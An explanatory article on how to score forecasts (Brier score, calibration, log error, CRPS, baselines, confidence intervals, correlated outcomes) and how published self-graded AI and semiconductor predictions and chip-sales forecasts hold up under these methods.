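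Kučinskas and colleagues say the index is strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader questions this in a comment under their article, and seems to be right about short lists of predictions. With one prediction, the index is just 100% minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so forecasters get the best expected score by exaggerating their confidence. The problem shrinks as the number of predictions grows. It would be safest to calculate the Brier score first and use the index only to explain it.

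### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. Five predictions can't show this, so suppose the invented forecaster goes on to make 100, with 20 at each of the same five probabilities:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 80% | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
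| 30% | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The Brier score for all 100 is 0.204. Murphy, the meteorologist who distinguished three kinds of good forecast, published a way of splitting such a score into three parts in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

0.204 = 0.006 − 0.042 + 0.240

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that came true. Despite the name, lower is better, and Waghmare and Ziegel call it miscalibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each row's share and the overall share, which is 60% here. It is high when the forecaster can separate events that will happen from events that won't. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 and depends only on the outcomes.

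In this case the forecaster is well calibrated but not very good at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, a skill called resolution. Separating calibration from resolution is useful because a forecaster can correct poor calibration by moving their probabilities up or down, but has to learn more about chips to improve their resolution.

Even 20 predictions per row is a small sample. The 70% row looks bad, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get 11 or fewer right out of 20 about one time in nine. With the original five predictions, the split would be meaningless because each row would contain only one prediction. Every row's share would be either 0% or 100%, so resolution would appear perfect.

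A forecaster can also easily be well calibrated without knowing anything about the likely outcome. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave that will elect one of 100 cardinals as pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is much worse calibrated, since one in five of the favourites was elected instead of one in ten, but the second forecast is clearly more useful. It also gets a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better). A calibration table therefore needs a Brier or log score next to it.

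### Predictions of a number

For a point forecast, the simplest measure is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. For METR's time horizon at the end of 2025, the old trend implied about 160 minutes and the outcome was 320, so the absolute error was about 160 minutes.

Absolute error is a poor measure for quantities that grow this fast. A forecast of 640 minutes would have been wrong by the same factor of two, but its absolute error would have been 320 minutes, twice as large. A forecaster scored in minutes would do well to guess low. The log error treats the two mistakes alike:

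log error = |ln(forecast / outcome)|

The log error is ln 2, or 0.69, in both cases. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends this approach for epidemics, which also grow exponentially. The log error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast, so it measures whether the forecaster got the pace right. The trend forecast assumed that horizons would double every seven months, and the outcome implied a doubling about every four. Graders of the AI 2027 scenario have used a related measure, the pace ratio.

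The log error has no units, as *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) notes, so a grader can average errors in dollars of chip sales with errors in minutes of time horizon. But it works only for positive quantities, so it can't be used for profits that might turn into losses. When Bosse, Abbott and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a log scale, the rankings also changed. The log scale penalized models more for missing the start of a rise and less for missing the fall after a peak. The same would probably happen with forecasts of the chip market, which also has booms and slumps. A buyer with a fixed budget may still care more about the error in dollars, so it makes sense to report both.

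Percentage error is very common in business, but it also favours low forecasts. A forecast of zero is never wrong by more than 100%, while a high forecast can be wrong by any amount. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* shows how large this bias can be in a simulation of a volatile asset price. A "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day had an average percentage error about one-eighteenth that of a "statistician" who knew exactly how the price behaved.

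Some forecasters give probabilities for a whole range of outcomes. The usual score for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each x, the square of the expression in brackets is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be at most x?" The CRPS adds up these squares over every possible x.

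The earlier analyst put 60% on chip sales of $100 billion and 40% on $200 billion, which means a 60% chance of sales staying below any threshold between the two figures. If sales turn out to be $200 billion, they are above all of those thresholds, so the gap is 0.6. Its square is 0.36 over a width of $100 billion, which gives a CRPS of $36 billion. If sales are $100 billion, the CRPS is $16 billion. The CRPS of a single number is its absolute error, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, so publishing only the median of $100 billion would score either zero or $100 billion. On the analyst's own odds, the expected score is $24 billion for the full forecast and $40 billion for the median, so the analyst does better by reporting the uncertainty.

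### Baselines and rival forecasters

Any of these scores is hard to judge alone, because some years are easier to predict than others. The remedy is to score a baseline forecast on the same questions and calculate the skill:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A skill of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and 1 means the forecasts were perfect. Three of the five invented predictions came true, so a natural baseline is to say 60% every time. That baseline scores 0.24, so the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.158/0.24, or about 0.34.

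But nobody knew in January that 60% would come true. A constant forecast of 60% scores better on these results than any other constant forecast, so it is a harder baseline to beat than any available at the time. If past lists had suggested that about 30% of such events happen, the baseline would have scored 0.33 and the forecaster's skill would have been 0.52. Against a baseline of 50%, the skill would have been 0.37. A grader who picks the baseline after seeing the results can therefore choose among quite different skill figures, so the baseline should be written down before the year starts.

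Metaculus uses 50% as its baseline for yes/no questions. Its Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so 50% earns zero and certainty about the right answer earns 100. The invented forecaster would average about +31. Metaculus says this baseline is pretty easy to beat, and a positive score shows only that the forecaster did better than someone who answered 50% every time.

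For numerical forecasts, a grader can divide the forecaster's average absolute error by the baseline's. A result below 1 means the forecaster was more accurate. A forecast of 240 minutes for METR's time horizon would have been 80 minutes out, against 160 for the trend, giving a ratio of 0.5. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that this measure is unreliable when it is calculated from a single period. Had the outcome been 161 minutes, the trend would have been one minute out and the forecaster's error 79 times as large, mostly because the trend was close by luck.

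Forecasters can also be scored against each other. Metaculus' Peer score is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If three people give an event 80%, 40% and 20% and it happens, they score about +104, 0 and −104. The scores on each question add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's score. But a positive score shows only that someone did better than the other participants, who may have been poor forecasters. *Scoring Rules*, a page on the Alignment Forum, adds that scores relative to the crowd encourage people to forecast only where they think they know more than the crowd.

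Timing complicates these comparisons. Metaculus lets people update their forecasts and averages each person's score over the whole time a question is open. A forecast revised a week before the deadline is much easier to get right than one printed in an annual list a year before it. A fair comparison would use the crowd's probability on the day the list came out.

### Weighting for difficulty

Peer scores need several people to answer the same questions, and most published lists have one author, so some graders instead weight each prediction by difficulty. Suppose one grader thinks the leaderboard prediction was the hardest of the five invented ones and gives them, in order, weights of 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The forecaster's hits earn 5 points out of 8, or 63%. Another grader thinks HBM prices were the hardest to predict and gives weights of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 1, which raises the score to 6 points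 out of 7, or 86%, even though the verdicts are the same and neither set of weights is unreasonable.

The weights are especially doubtful when the grader chooses them after the deadline, because events that have happened tend to seem likely in hindsight. It is better to set the weights when the predictions are published, or to base them on something the grader doesn't control, such as a prediction market's price on that day.

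Leaving out the weights doesn't solve the problem, because some questions still affect a plain average more than others. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the other questions. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events, but lowers the Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster gets the better average score, about 0.10 against 0.125 (lower is better), because even perfect forecasts of the rare events improve the score only a little. Someone who foresees rare disruptions to the chip supply would look mediocre on such a list, even though their forecasts might be the most valuable.

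A more systematic method estimates difficulty from the forecasts themselves. *An IRT forecasting model* applies a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each exam question and the ability of each student together. Events take the place of questions and forecasters the place of students, so that people who chose easy events don't look more expert than they are. The method needs many forecasters whose questions overlap.

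Such adjustments also rely on assumptions. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute, adjusts Brier scores for difficulty to compare language models with superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while the models are now answering different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the comparison, but it is right that the result depends on how well the adjustment works.

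### How much a short record can show

One verdict can substantially change the score of a short list. If the Chinese model had led the leaderboard, the invented forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.078 instead of 0.158.

For a hit rate, a confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. The formula in most introductory courses, h ± z√(h(1 − h)/n), where h is the hit rate and n the number of predictions, works badly on short lists. For four hits out of five it gives a range of 45% to 115%. For ten out of ten it gives a range of exactly 100% to 100%, as if the author could never be wrong. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend the Wilson interval for small samples:

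[h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this gives a 95% interval. It works only when every verdict is a hit or a miss, so it suits the strict hit rate but not the one that gives half credit.

| Hits | Hit rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% |

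Someone who publishes ten predictions a year and gets 70% right needs about three years before the interval excludes 50%. That threshold is meaningful only if the predictions were about as hard as coin tosses.

Even these intervals are too narrow for most lists about AI and chips, because the formula assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose that a list has twenty predictions that all depend on whether the AI boom continues, such as higher Nvidia revenue, more data-centre spending and a shortage of HBM. The boom has a 70% chance of continuing. Each prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't, which makes 69% overall. The author would get about 14 right on average, but will probably get either about 18 or about 4, and hardly ever 14.

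Statisticians describe this with an effective number of predictions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes. Twenty predictions count as twenty if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes groups of perfectly correlated test questions the same way. In the boom example ρ is about 0.48, so the twenty predictions carry about as much information as two independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.2 reduces them to the equivalent of about four independent predictions, which would widen the interval for a 70% hit rate to roughly 27% to 94%.

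Calibration has the same problem. An author who gave all twenty predictions a 69% probability would look too cautious if the boom continued and far too confident if it ended, even though 69% was the right probability.

Correlation also rewards gambling. Suppose a rival assumes that the boom will continue and gives every prediction a 90% chance. On average this is the worse strategy, with an expected Brier score of 0.258 against 0.214 for the honest author. But if the boom does continue, which happens 70% of the time, the rival wins with a score of 0.090 against 0.134. With many such rivals, the top of a one-year ranking will probably go to people who bet everything on the right scenario. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each one.

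Metaculus changes the weights of highly correlated questions in its tournaments. Someone grading a published list can similarly group the predictions that depend on the same thing and report the number of groups. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the result. For predictions about AI and chips, those periods would have to include a year when spending fell as well as years when it rose.

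## Writers and analysts who grade their own AI predictions

Since 2018, Nathan Benaich and his team have ended each annual State of AI Report with forecasts for the next twelve months and published a verdict on each forecast a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

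| Report | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
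| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The 95% Wilson interval for the strict rate runs from 36% to 59%, so the team's long-run rate could be above or below half. The record can't show whether the team forecasts better or worse than someone who gets 40% or 55% of similar forecasts right. The interval for the 2025 forecasts alone is wider, from 6% to 51%.

Those 2025 forecasts have the lowest strict rate. At the earlier reports' rate of 53%, two or fewer hits out of ten would happen about one year in 25, though the worst of eight years tends to look unlikely when picked out afterwards. The wording probably explains part of the drop. Four of the five partials combined two events that both had to happen. One required a film made with AI to win "major audience praise" and spark a backlash. The short *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to screen it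 after a backlash, but the team found no broad acclaim.

The team also forecast that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections. They marked this forecast partial before the November elections that would decide it. Leaving it open until then would have been cleaner.

### Lenient and harsh verdicts

The team publishes a reason with each verdict, and these reasons reveal some leniency. A 2021 forecast said that small hybrid models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with ten times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The State of AI Report counts this as a hit because Google's MaxViT "almost matched" the record, with 89.53% accuracy against 90.88%. MaxViT also had only about five times fewer parameters. The team's own rules class a forecast that approaches a threshold without crossing it as a partial.

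The team also graded itself correct on its forecast that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. It cited one song that "already did this" and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

In a third case, the wording of the forecast changed. The scorecard now lists a 2023 forecast that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a company making chips for inference (running a trained model). According to a note beside the verdict, the 2024 edition broadened the forecast to this wording, although the team's stated policy is never to edit a forecast after publication. The team scored the forecast as a hit but cited no acquisition in its reasoning.

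Some hits depend on how a term is defined. In 2022 the State of AI Report team predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations", which work on making AI systems do what people intend. *The Calls We Got Right* cites $450 million raised by Anthropic, which does safety research but also builds and sells AI models.

Harsh verdicts are rarer, but the team gave one to its 2022 prediction that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with an organisation focused on artificial general intelligence. It scored the prediction as only partially correct because Nvidia invested in several such companies, not just one. Removing the hits for MaxViT, the song and the chip company, and upgrading the Nvidia forecast to a hit, would lower the strict rate from 48% to 45%, a small change compared with an interval 23 points wide.

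Readers' objections can lead an author to correct a lenient grade. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives letter grades to 31 predictions with horizons of up to three years, including an A+ for one that was certain to come true, "The sun rises and the sun falls". The author first gave an A to a prediction that someone from the rationalist or effective altruism communities would commit a serious crime to stop an AI company's progress. He cut the grade to D+ after commenters pointed out that the killings he cited had nothing to do with stopping AI. Others objected to an A+ for the prediction that AI could write a book from a page of instructions, because a human author had guided the book at length, but he kept that grade.

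### Chips and the other topics

The team's table of results by topic covers only the reports from 2018 to 2024 and includes 57 of their 59 forecasts. The two it omits are a miss on the growth of a programming framework, filed under "Tools", and a hit on new university degrees in AI, filed under "Talent".

| Topic | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | With half credit | 95% interval, strict hits |
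|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 40% to 89% |
| Policy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 19% to 81% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| Media | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% | 33% to 77% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% | 14% to 69% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% | 5% to 70% |
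| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% | 5% to 70% |

The team concludes that it predicts the technology and its builders better than it predicts dealmakers and governments. That may be true, but the table isn't enough to establish it, because every interval includes the range from 40% to 69%. Outside hardware, the team got 28 of its 51 forecasts (55%) fully right. With the same 55% chance on each hardware forecast, it would get three or fewer out of eight fully right about one time in four.

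Two of the team's three hardware hits were predictions that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm and that challengers would not dent Nvidia's market position. The third is the forecast that the team broadened. So the team has no clear hit on a change in the chip industry that it said would occur. The closest is the partial on Nvidia's investments. Its misses include predictions of a wave of takeovers among AI chip start-ups and of the closure or cheap sale of a prominent one. None of the 2025 forecasts was about hardware, so these eight are still the team's whole record on that topic.

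### Whether a coin flip is the right comparison

Benaich's team argues that "the honest benchmark is not a coin flip" for its strict rate of 48%, because most of its forecasts are about events with a low base rate. If so, 48% would be a good result. But the team doesn't publish base rates for its forecasts, so readers can't see how far it beat them.

Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) provides the one outside estimate of how hard the predictions were. It asked forecasters how many of that year's eight predictions the report's team would mark as true. The median answer from 31 forecasters was four, and the actual number was five. The forecasters apparently gave the predictions about a 50% chance each, on average, though they may have allowed for generous grading because they were predicting the team's verdicts. Getting one more right than expected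 in a single year is very little evidence of skill.

Safe predictions don't explain the team's record. Only five of the 69 forecasts, including the two about Nvidia, were predictions that things would stay much as they were. Four of those five were hits, and the strict rate without the five is 45%.

Vague predictions are a bigger problem. In 2018 the team predicted that a laboratory in China would make "a significant research breakthrough". Its evidence that this came true was that Chinese teams had won a video-recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes. A grader could probably find something comparable in any recent year. In 2021 the team predicted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would make a major breakthrough in the physical sciences, and it counted three papers in mathematics and materials science as fulfilling the prediction. The list also includes predictions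 that were unlikely to come true, so an average chance of about 50% seems more plausible than the low base rates the team claims.

### Predictions that come true late

The team also says its forecasts missed more on timing than on direction. The forecast about Taiwanese and South Korean chips needed about three extra years, and ASML took "years longer to approach" a market value of $500 billion. Many people would give some credit for being early, which would raise the hit rate.

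HunterJay, who works on field robotics at a start-up, wrote *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* on October 6, 2023 to help decide what to work on next. He put every prediction at "about 40%-70%" rather than giving each its own probability. He graded the list after 15 months and again after 27.

In his second review, 7 of 13 claims about 2024 were more true than false. One, that models could do "pretty much any task" with human guidance but would sometimes get things wrong, was too vague to judge. Three others came true less than a year late: that AI agents would be useful for basic computer tasks, that limits on how much text a model can take in would stop mattering for writing, and that AI would help select training data. Two were still false at the end of 2025, including one about online learning, in which a model regularly updates itself from its own use.

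| Rule for the 13 claims about 2024 | True | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original deadline | 7 | 54% |
| Give late predictions one more year | 10 | 77% |
| Move every deadline by one year | 9 | 69% |

The large improvement in the second row doesn't show more skill, because the later deadline made the predictions easier. Suppose a claim has a 55% chance of coming true by the end of 2024 and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance of coming true in 2025. Its chance of coming true by the end of 2025 is about 78%, almost exactly HunterJay's score.

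Extending the deadline also helps only predictions that something will happen. He correctly predicted that long-horizon agents still wouldn't work well enough for production and would fail on tasks longer than about half an hour. But in January 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, at more than five hours, so this claim would probably have become false with an extra year. The third row counts it as false, since extending deadlines only for the misses would inflate the score.

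The list of claims also changed between the reviews. In the first, HunterJay graded 14 claims about 2024 and marked one, that agents would quickly become useful, mostly false. That claim is missing from the second tally. It would probably have counted as late too, since he reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was writing nearly all his code by December 2025.

For 2025 he judged six of ten claims true, two debatable and two false, but he called three of the six true ones trivial. For example, 70% was too low a probability for "LLMs improve on traditional LLM tasks". Over both years, 13 of 23 claims (57%) came true, or 10 of 20 without the three trivial ones. Both results fall within his stated range, but so would anything from 8 to 14 out of 20, so this is a very easy test of calibration.

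His largest omission, which his score doesn't reflect, was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By his account, they became the dominant approach about a year after he wrote. He also expected too much of robots and too little of AI-generated video. He had raised his video predictions after a friend who read the draft told him they were too low, but he didn't raise them enough.

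### Predictions that someone else collects

Some graders start with other people's predictions. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* evaluated 12 predictions about 2025 made between 2023 and 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false, mostly false or likely false. The partly correct prediction was that within a year most people would stop using Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model during training. A rival algorithm did become popular.

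Nine of the ten failed predictions overestimated AI. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. Another forecaster expected a model to score 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. The exception was Taylor's own 2023 prediction that language models would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle that is easy for people. She now says she underestimated their progress.

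These verdicts also depend on the grading rules. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. Taylor marked this false, though a single failure is weak evidence against a 60% forecast. Another prediction was that an open model as good as OpenAI's o3 would run on fairly little memory by the third quarter of 2025. DeepSeek released a comparable model in the fourth quarter.

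Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. For an earlier collection, *2023 in AI predictions*, she had set herself an email reminder whenever she came across a prediction. Readers asked why that list had so few forecasts of slow progress. She replied that long timelines seemed to her the default view and that people around her were making more specific predictions of fast progress. She then added several sceptical forecasts, but most won't come due for decades.

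The effect could be large. Each of the nine overestimates has an opposite that would have been correct, such as "no AI will score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025". If Taylor had also found nine people who published those opposites, her tally would have been 10 correct out of 21 instead of 1 out of 12, even though AI had made the same progress that year. Her result is therefore good evidence that bold short-term claims about AI in 2025 usually failed, but weak evidence about forecasters in general.

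### Two sceptics

The one correct prediction in that collection came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on a set of tasks for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. In 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but would not pass any four of the tasks.

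This prediction came true and had a clear threshold, but it was cautious, because the outcome was far below four. A limit of one task would have been more informative. Marcus added that he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI reliably solved none of them, which no outcome could contradict. For 2026, he predicts that humanoid household robots will be "all demo and very little product", which will be harder to grade unless someone defines how many robots count as "very little".

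Rodney Brooks, a roboticist sceptical of much of the excitement about AI, has a longer record. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and promised to review them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh review. The next, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he failed to foresee in 2018. Few self-graders report either, although a prediction that was nearly wrong can show as much about a forecaster's judgement as one that was wrong.

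Brooks retired the tables for his 2018 predictions in mid-2026. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) explains that fewer of the predicted dates remain and that many things have gone in directions nobody expected. He will keep writing annual updates on the same three subjects and will also track five newer "directional" predictions, which run to January 1, 2036, from *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025). One is that the successful quantum computers will emulate physical systems directly instead of performing general computation. Someone will have to decide in 2036 which machines were successful, so the new predictions look harder to grade than the dated ones they replace.

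Sceptics also have an advantage over a single year, because for most questions about breakthroughs it is safer to predict that nothing will happen in that time. A fair test of either record would compare each prediction with the probability that informed people gave the event at the time.

### Stock picks and the rising market

Doug O'Laughlin writes Fabricated Knowledge (2026), a newsletter about the semiconductor industry. In January 2025 he and a co-author published an outlook for the year. A year later he graded its main calls, and one he had made in August, by how share prices had moved.

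| Call | His verdict | Share prices in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Optical components do best | Worked | Lumentum +331%, Tower +128%, Fabrinet +107% |
| HBM does well | Worked | Micron +228% |
| Nvidia's gains moderate | Worked | +35%, after +178% in 2024 |
| Intel recovers (from August) | Worked | +75% |
| Four smaller companies | Worked | Rambus +72%, SiTime +58%, Monolithic Power +54%, Lattice +31% |
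| AMD does badly | Didn't | +78% |
| Avoid flash memory and hard disks | Didn't | Western Digital +270% |
| Automotive chips recover | Didn't | Onsemi −12%, Mobileye −48% |
| Chipmaking equipment does moderately | Didn't | Lam Research +139%, KLA +93% |

If each of the four smaller companies counts separately, eight of 12 calls worked, or 67%. But the large chip shares all rose strongly in 2025, so the picks have to be compared with the market.

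Tiger Brokers' *2025 Recap* gives the year's gains as nearly 54% for ASML, about 52% for TSMC, just over 50% for Broadcom and about 40% for Nvidia. Equal investments in these four well-known companies would have gained about 49%, which can serve as a rough benchmark, although an index of all chip shares would be better. By this benchmark, Lattice was a poor choice and Monolithic Power and SiTime were barely worth picking, although O'Laughlin lists all three as having worked. The Intel call needs a separate benchmark that starts in August.

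Equal stakes in optics, Micron, the four smaller companies and automotive chips would still have returned about 86%. Without optics and Micron, the return falls to 37%, below the benchmark. So O'Laughlin's advantage came from two calls, both of which relied on AI spending spreading from Nvidia to its suppliers. This calculation assumes that the scorecard lists the shares he recommended in January, not shares chosen afterwards because they best illustrated each theme.

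His scorecard leaves out a mistake that he describes in the text of his review. During the year he became very pessimistic about the trade war and, by his own account, changed his mind too late. A subscriber who followed his advice month by month might have done much worse than the January calls suggest.

His largest errors on memory and equipment came from expecting both to do far worse than they did. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note* graded seven semiconductor predictions after six months and found that they had underestimated how long AI would keep lifting demand for memory. Analysts had learned over decades to fear the end of a memory boom. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that chips for generative AI would be worth "more than" $50 billion in 2024, and later put the market at over $125 billion. The prediction was literally correct, but Deloitte calls it "much too conservative".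 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that one of her January forecasts of AI capabilities looked too conservative by early March.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

In *Grading 2025 Predictions*, the investor Tunguz gave himself 7.85 out of 10, counting fractions of a point. That score would put him at the top of a table of these records.

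| Record | Horizon | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | One year | Himself | 79% |
| Fabricated Knowledge | Up to one year | Its writer | 67% |
| HunterJay, claims about 2025 | 27 months | Himself | 60% |
| HunterJay, claims about 2024 | 15 months | Himself | 54% |
| State of AI Report | One year | Its authors | 48% |
| Taylor | Up to about two years | The collector | 8% |

The order of HunterJay's and Benaich's records depends on how each grader treats predictions that were mostly right, and swapping their rules would reverse it. HunterJay counts such predictions as true. Three of his seven successes for 2024 were only "mostly true" in his first review, so a strict count gives him 4 of 13, or 31%. If Benaich's team counted its 13 partials as true, its rate would rise to 67%.

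Fractional scores make this worse because a grader can give partial credit for almost any outcome. Tunguz predicted that the market for new share listings would do very well. Software listings rose from 21 to 46, but some of the new companies were trading below their last private valuations, and he gave himself 0.6. Another grader could reasonably have chosen 0.3 or 0.9. Using an outside grader doesn't remove the problem. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt had three AI assistants grade his list. ChatGPT gave him 8 out of 10 for predicting that Google would consolidate its lead in AI video, even though it noted that rivals had narrowed the gap.

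The predictions themselves are even less alike. Benaich's list includes court cases, elections and takeovers, whereas HunterJay wrote almost entirely about what AI systems would be able to do. O'Laughlin picked shares in a rising market, and Taylor collected claims she noticed because they were bold. A difference of 20 points between two of these records could come entirely from the choice of questions.

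To rank these forecasters, someone would have to give them the same questions and deadlines and grade all the answers by one rule. The Metaculus question about the 2020 report came fairly close, but its 31 forecasters estimated only how many of the eight predictions would come true. If they had given a probability for each one, a grader could have checked whether Benaich's team was choosing events that other people thought unlikely.

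## Forecasts of chip sales and AI spending

Forecasts of annual chip sales are easier to compare fairly than lists of predictions. Each winter, research firms and independent analysts forecast the same number, the growth of worldwide semiconductor sales in the coming calendar year. WSTS later publishes the actual figure, so scorers don't have to decide how generously to interpret each forecast.

Semiconductor Intelligence, a consulting firm, gives a "virtual award" for the most accurate public forecast. *Semiconductor Intelligence forecasts 30% semi growth this year* (Manners, 2026) explains that a forecast qualifies if it is published between October of the previous year and early March, before WSTS releases its January figures. Qualifying forecasts therefore look about ten to fifteen months ahead. The firm also publishes its own forecast, but it has little room to favour itself because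 judging accuracy only involves comparing two percentages.

### From units and prices to a total

Analysts usually start by estimating how many chips device makers will need, using forecasts for products such as smartphones, PCs and cars. In early 2024, IDC, a market research firm, expected smartphone shipments to grow 3.8% and PC shipments 3.4%, while S&P Global Mobility expected car production to fall 0.4%, according to *SI predicts 2024 growth of 18%* (2024).

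Device makers sometimes have a stockpile of chips to use up before they buy more. Chip sales then fall further than device sales, and they recover faster once the stockpile is gone. IDC's *Semiconductor Market to Grow 20.2% in 2024 to $633 Billion* (2023) based its forecast largely on PC and phone makers finishing their stockpiles. IDC also expected chipmakers to hold back production, which would support prices.

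Forecasters also use company guidance, the revenue that chipmakers tell investors to expect next quarter. It can be very accurate. Guidance for the last quarter of 2024 averaged 3% growth, weighted by company size, according to Clarke's *Chip market to weaken in 2025, says Semiconductor Intelligence*. Sales that quarter rose 3.0%, according to *Global Semiconductor Sales Up 19.1% in 2024; Double-Digit Growth Projected in 2025* (2025) from SIA, the American chip industry's trade association, which publishes WSTS data. But guidance seldom covers more than one quarter, and Semiconductor Intelligence's forecast for the whole of 2025 was almost 20 percentage points too low.

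Analysts also can't simply add up company revenues. Clarke points out that Nvidia's revenue includes memory it buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, so a sum would count that memory twice.

Sales growth depends on both the number of chips and their average price:

sales growth = (1 + unit growth) × (1 + price growth) − 1

In June 2026, *Semiconductor Market Outlook* (Metodiev, 2026) forecast that the industry would ship 9% more chips that year and that its revenue would rise 98%, so the average price would rise about 82%. Metodiev, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, calls memory "the swing factor". For DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers, he forecast 19% more bits and 288% more revenue, which would more than triple the price per bit.

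Memory prices move so much because new factories take years to build and standard memory chips from different makers are largely interchangeable. When demand exceeds supply, makers can't quickly produce more, so buyers bid up the price. When there is a glut, the price collapses.

Two forecasts for 2024 show how much expectations for memory chips affect the total. WSTS expected memory sales to grow 44.8% and sales of all other chips to grow 6.5%, for 13.1% overall. Gartner expected 66% for memory and 16.8% overall. Memory was about 17% of the market in the WSTS forecast. If Gartner used a similar share, it expected sales of other chips to grow about 6.7%, almost the same as WSTS did, and nearly all of the difference between the two totals came from memory.

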